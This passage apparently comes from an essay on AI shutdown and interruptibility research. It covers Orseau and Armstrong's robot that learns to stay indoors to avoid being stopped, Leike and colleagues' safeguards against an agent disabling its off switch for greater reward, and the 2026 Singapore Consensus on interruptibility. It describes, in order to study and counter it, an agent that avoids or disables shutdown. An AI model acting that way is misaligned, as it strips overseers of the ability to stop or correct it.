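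Specialists in learning algorithms would instead ask whether being stopped has taught the robot to avoid the places where people stop it. Even if a lock keeps it from reaching its switch, the robot might still learn to stay indoors, as the one in Orseau and Armstrong's example did.

Leike and colleagues had hopes for the reward function, but they also proposed other safeguards. They suggested blocking some actions, because an agent can make up for a penalty with a larger reward later. For example, a penalty of 100 for disabling an off switch does not deter a robot that expects to earn another 150 by staying on. They also suggested having an agent write out a plan for the user to approve before another part of the system carried it out, and using formal verification to check properties such as how an agent treats its off switch. These measures would still require people to recognise which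 actions and plans were dangerous. The agenda excluded the question of when an agent should disobey its user.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus most closely resembles the assurance category, because it keeps shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning. It makes interruptibility one of ten principles for managing AI agents. It also divides the work more explicitly than the earlier documents did, with developers building the controls and the organisations that deploy an agent deciding when to use them. The principles explicitly exclude agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue the wrong goals, the kind of agent MIRI's shutdown problem was about.
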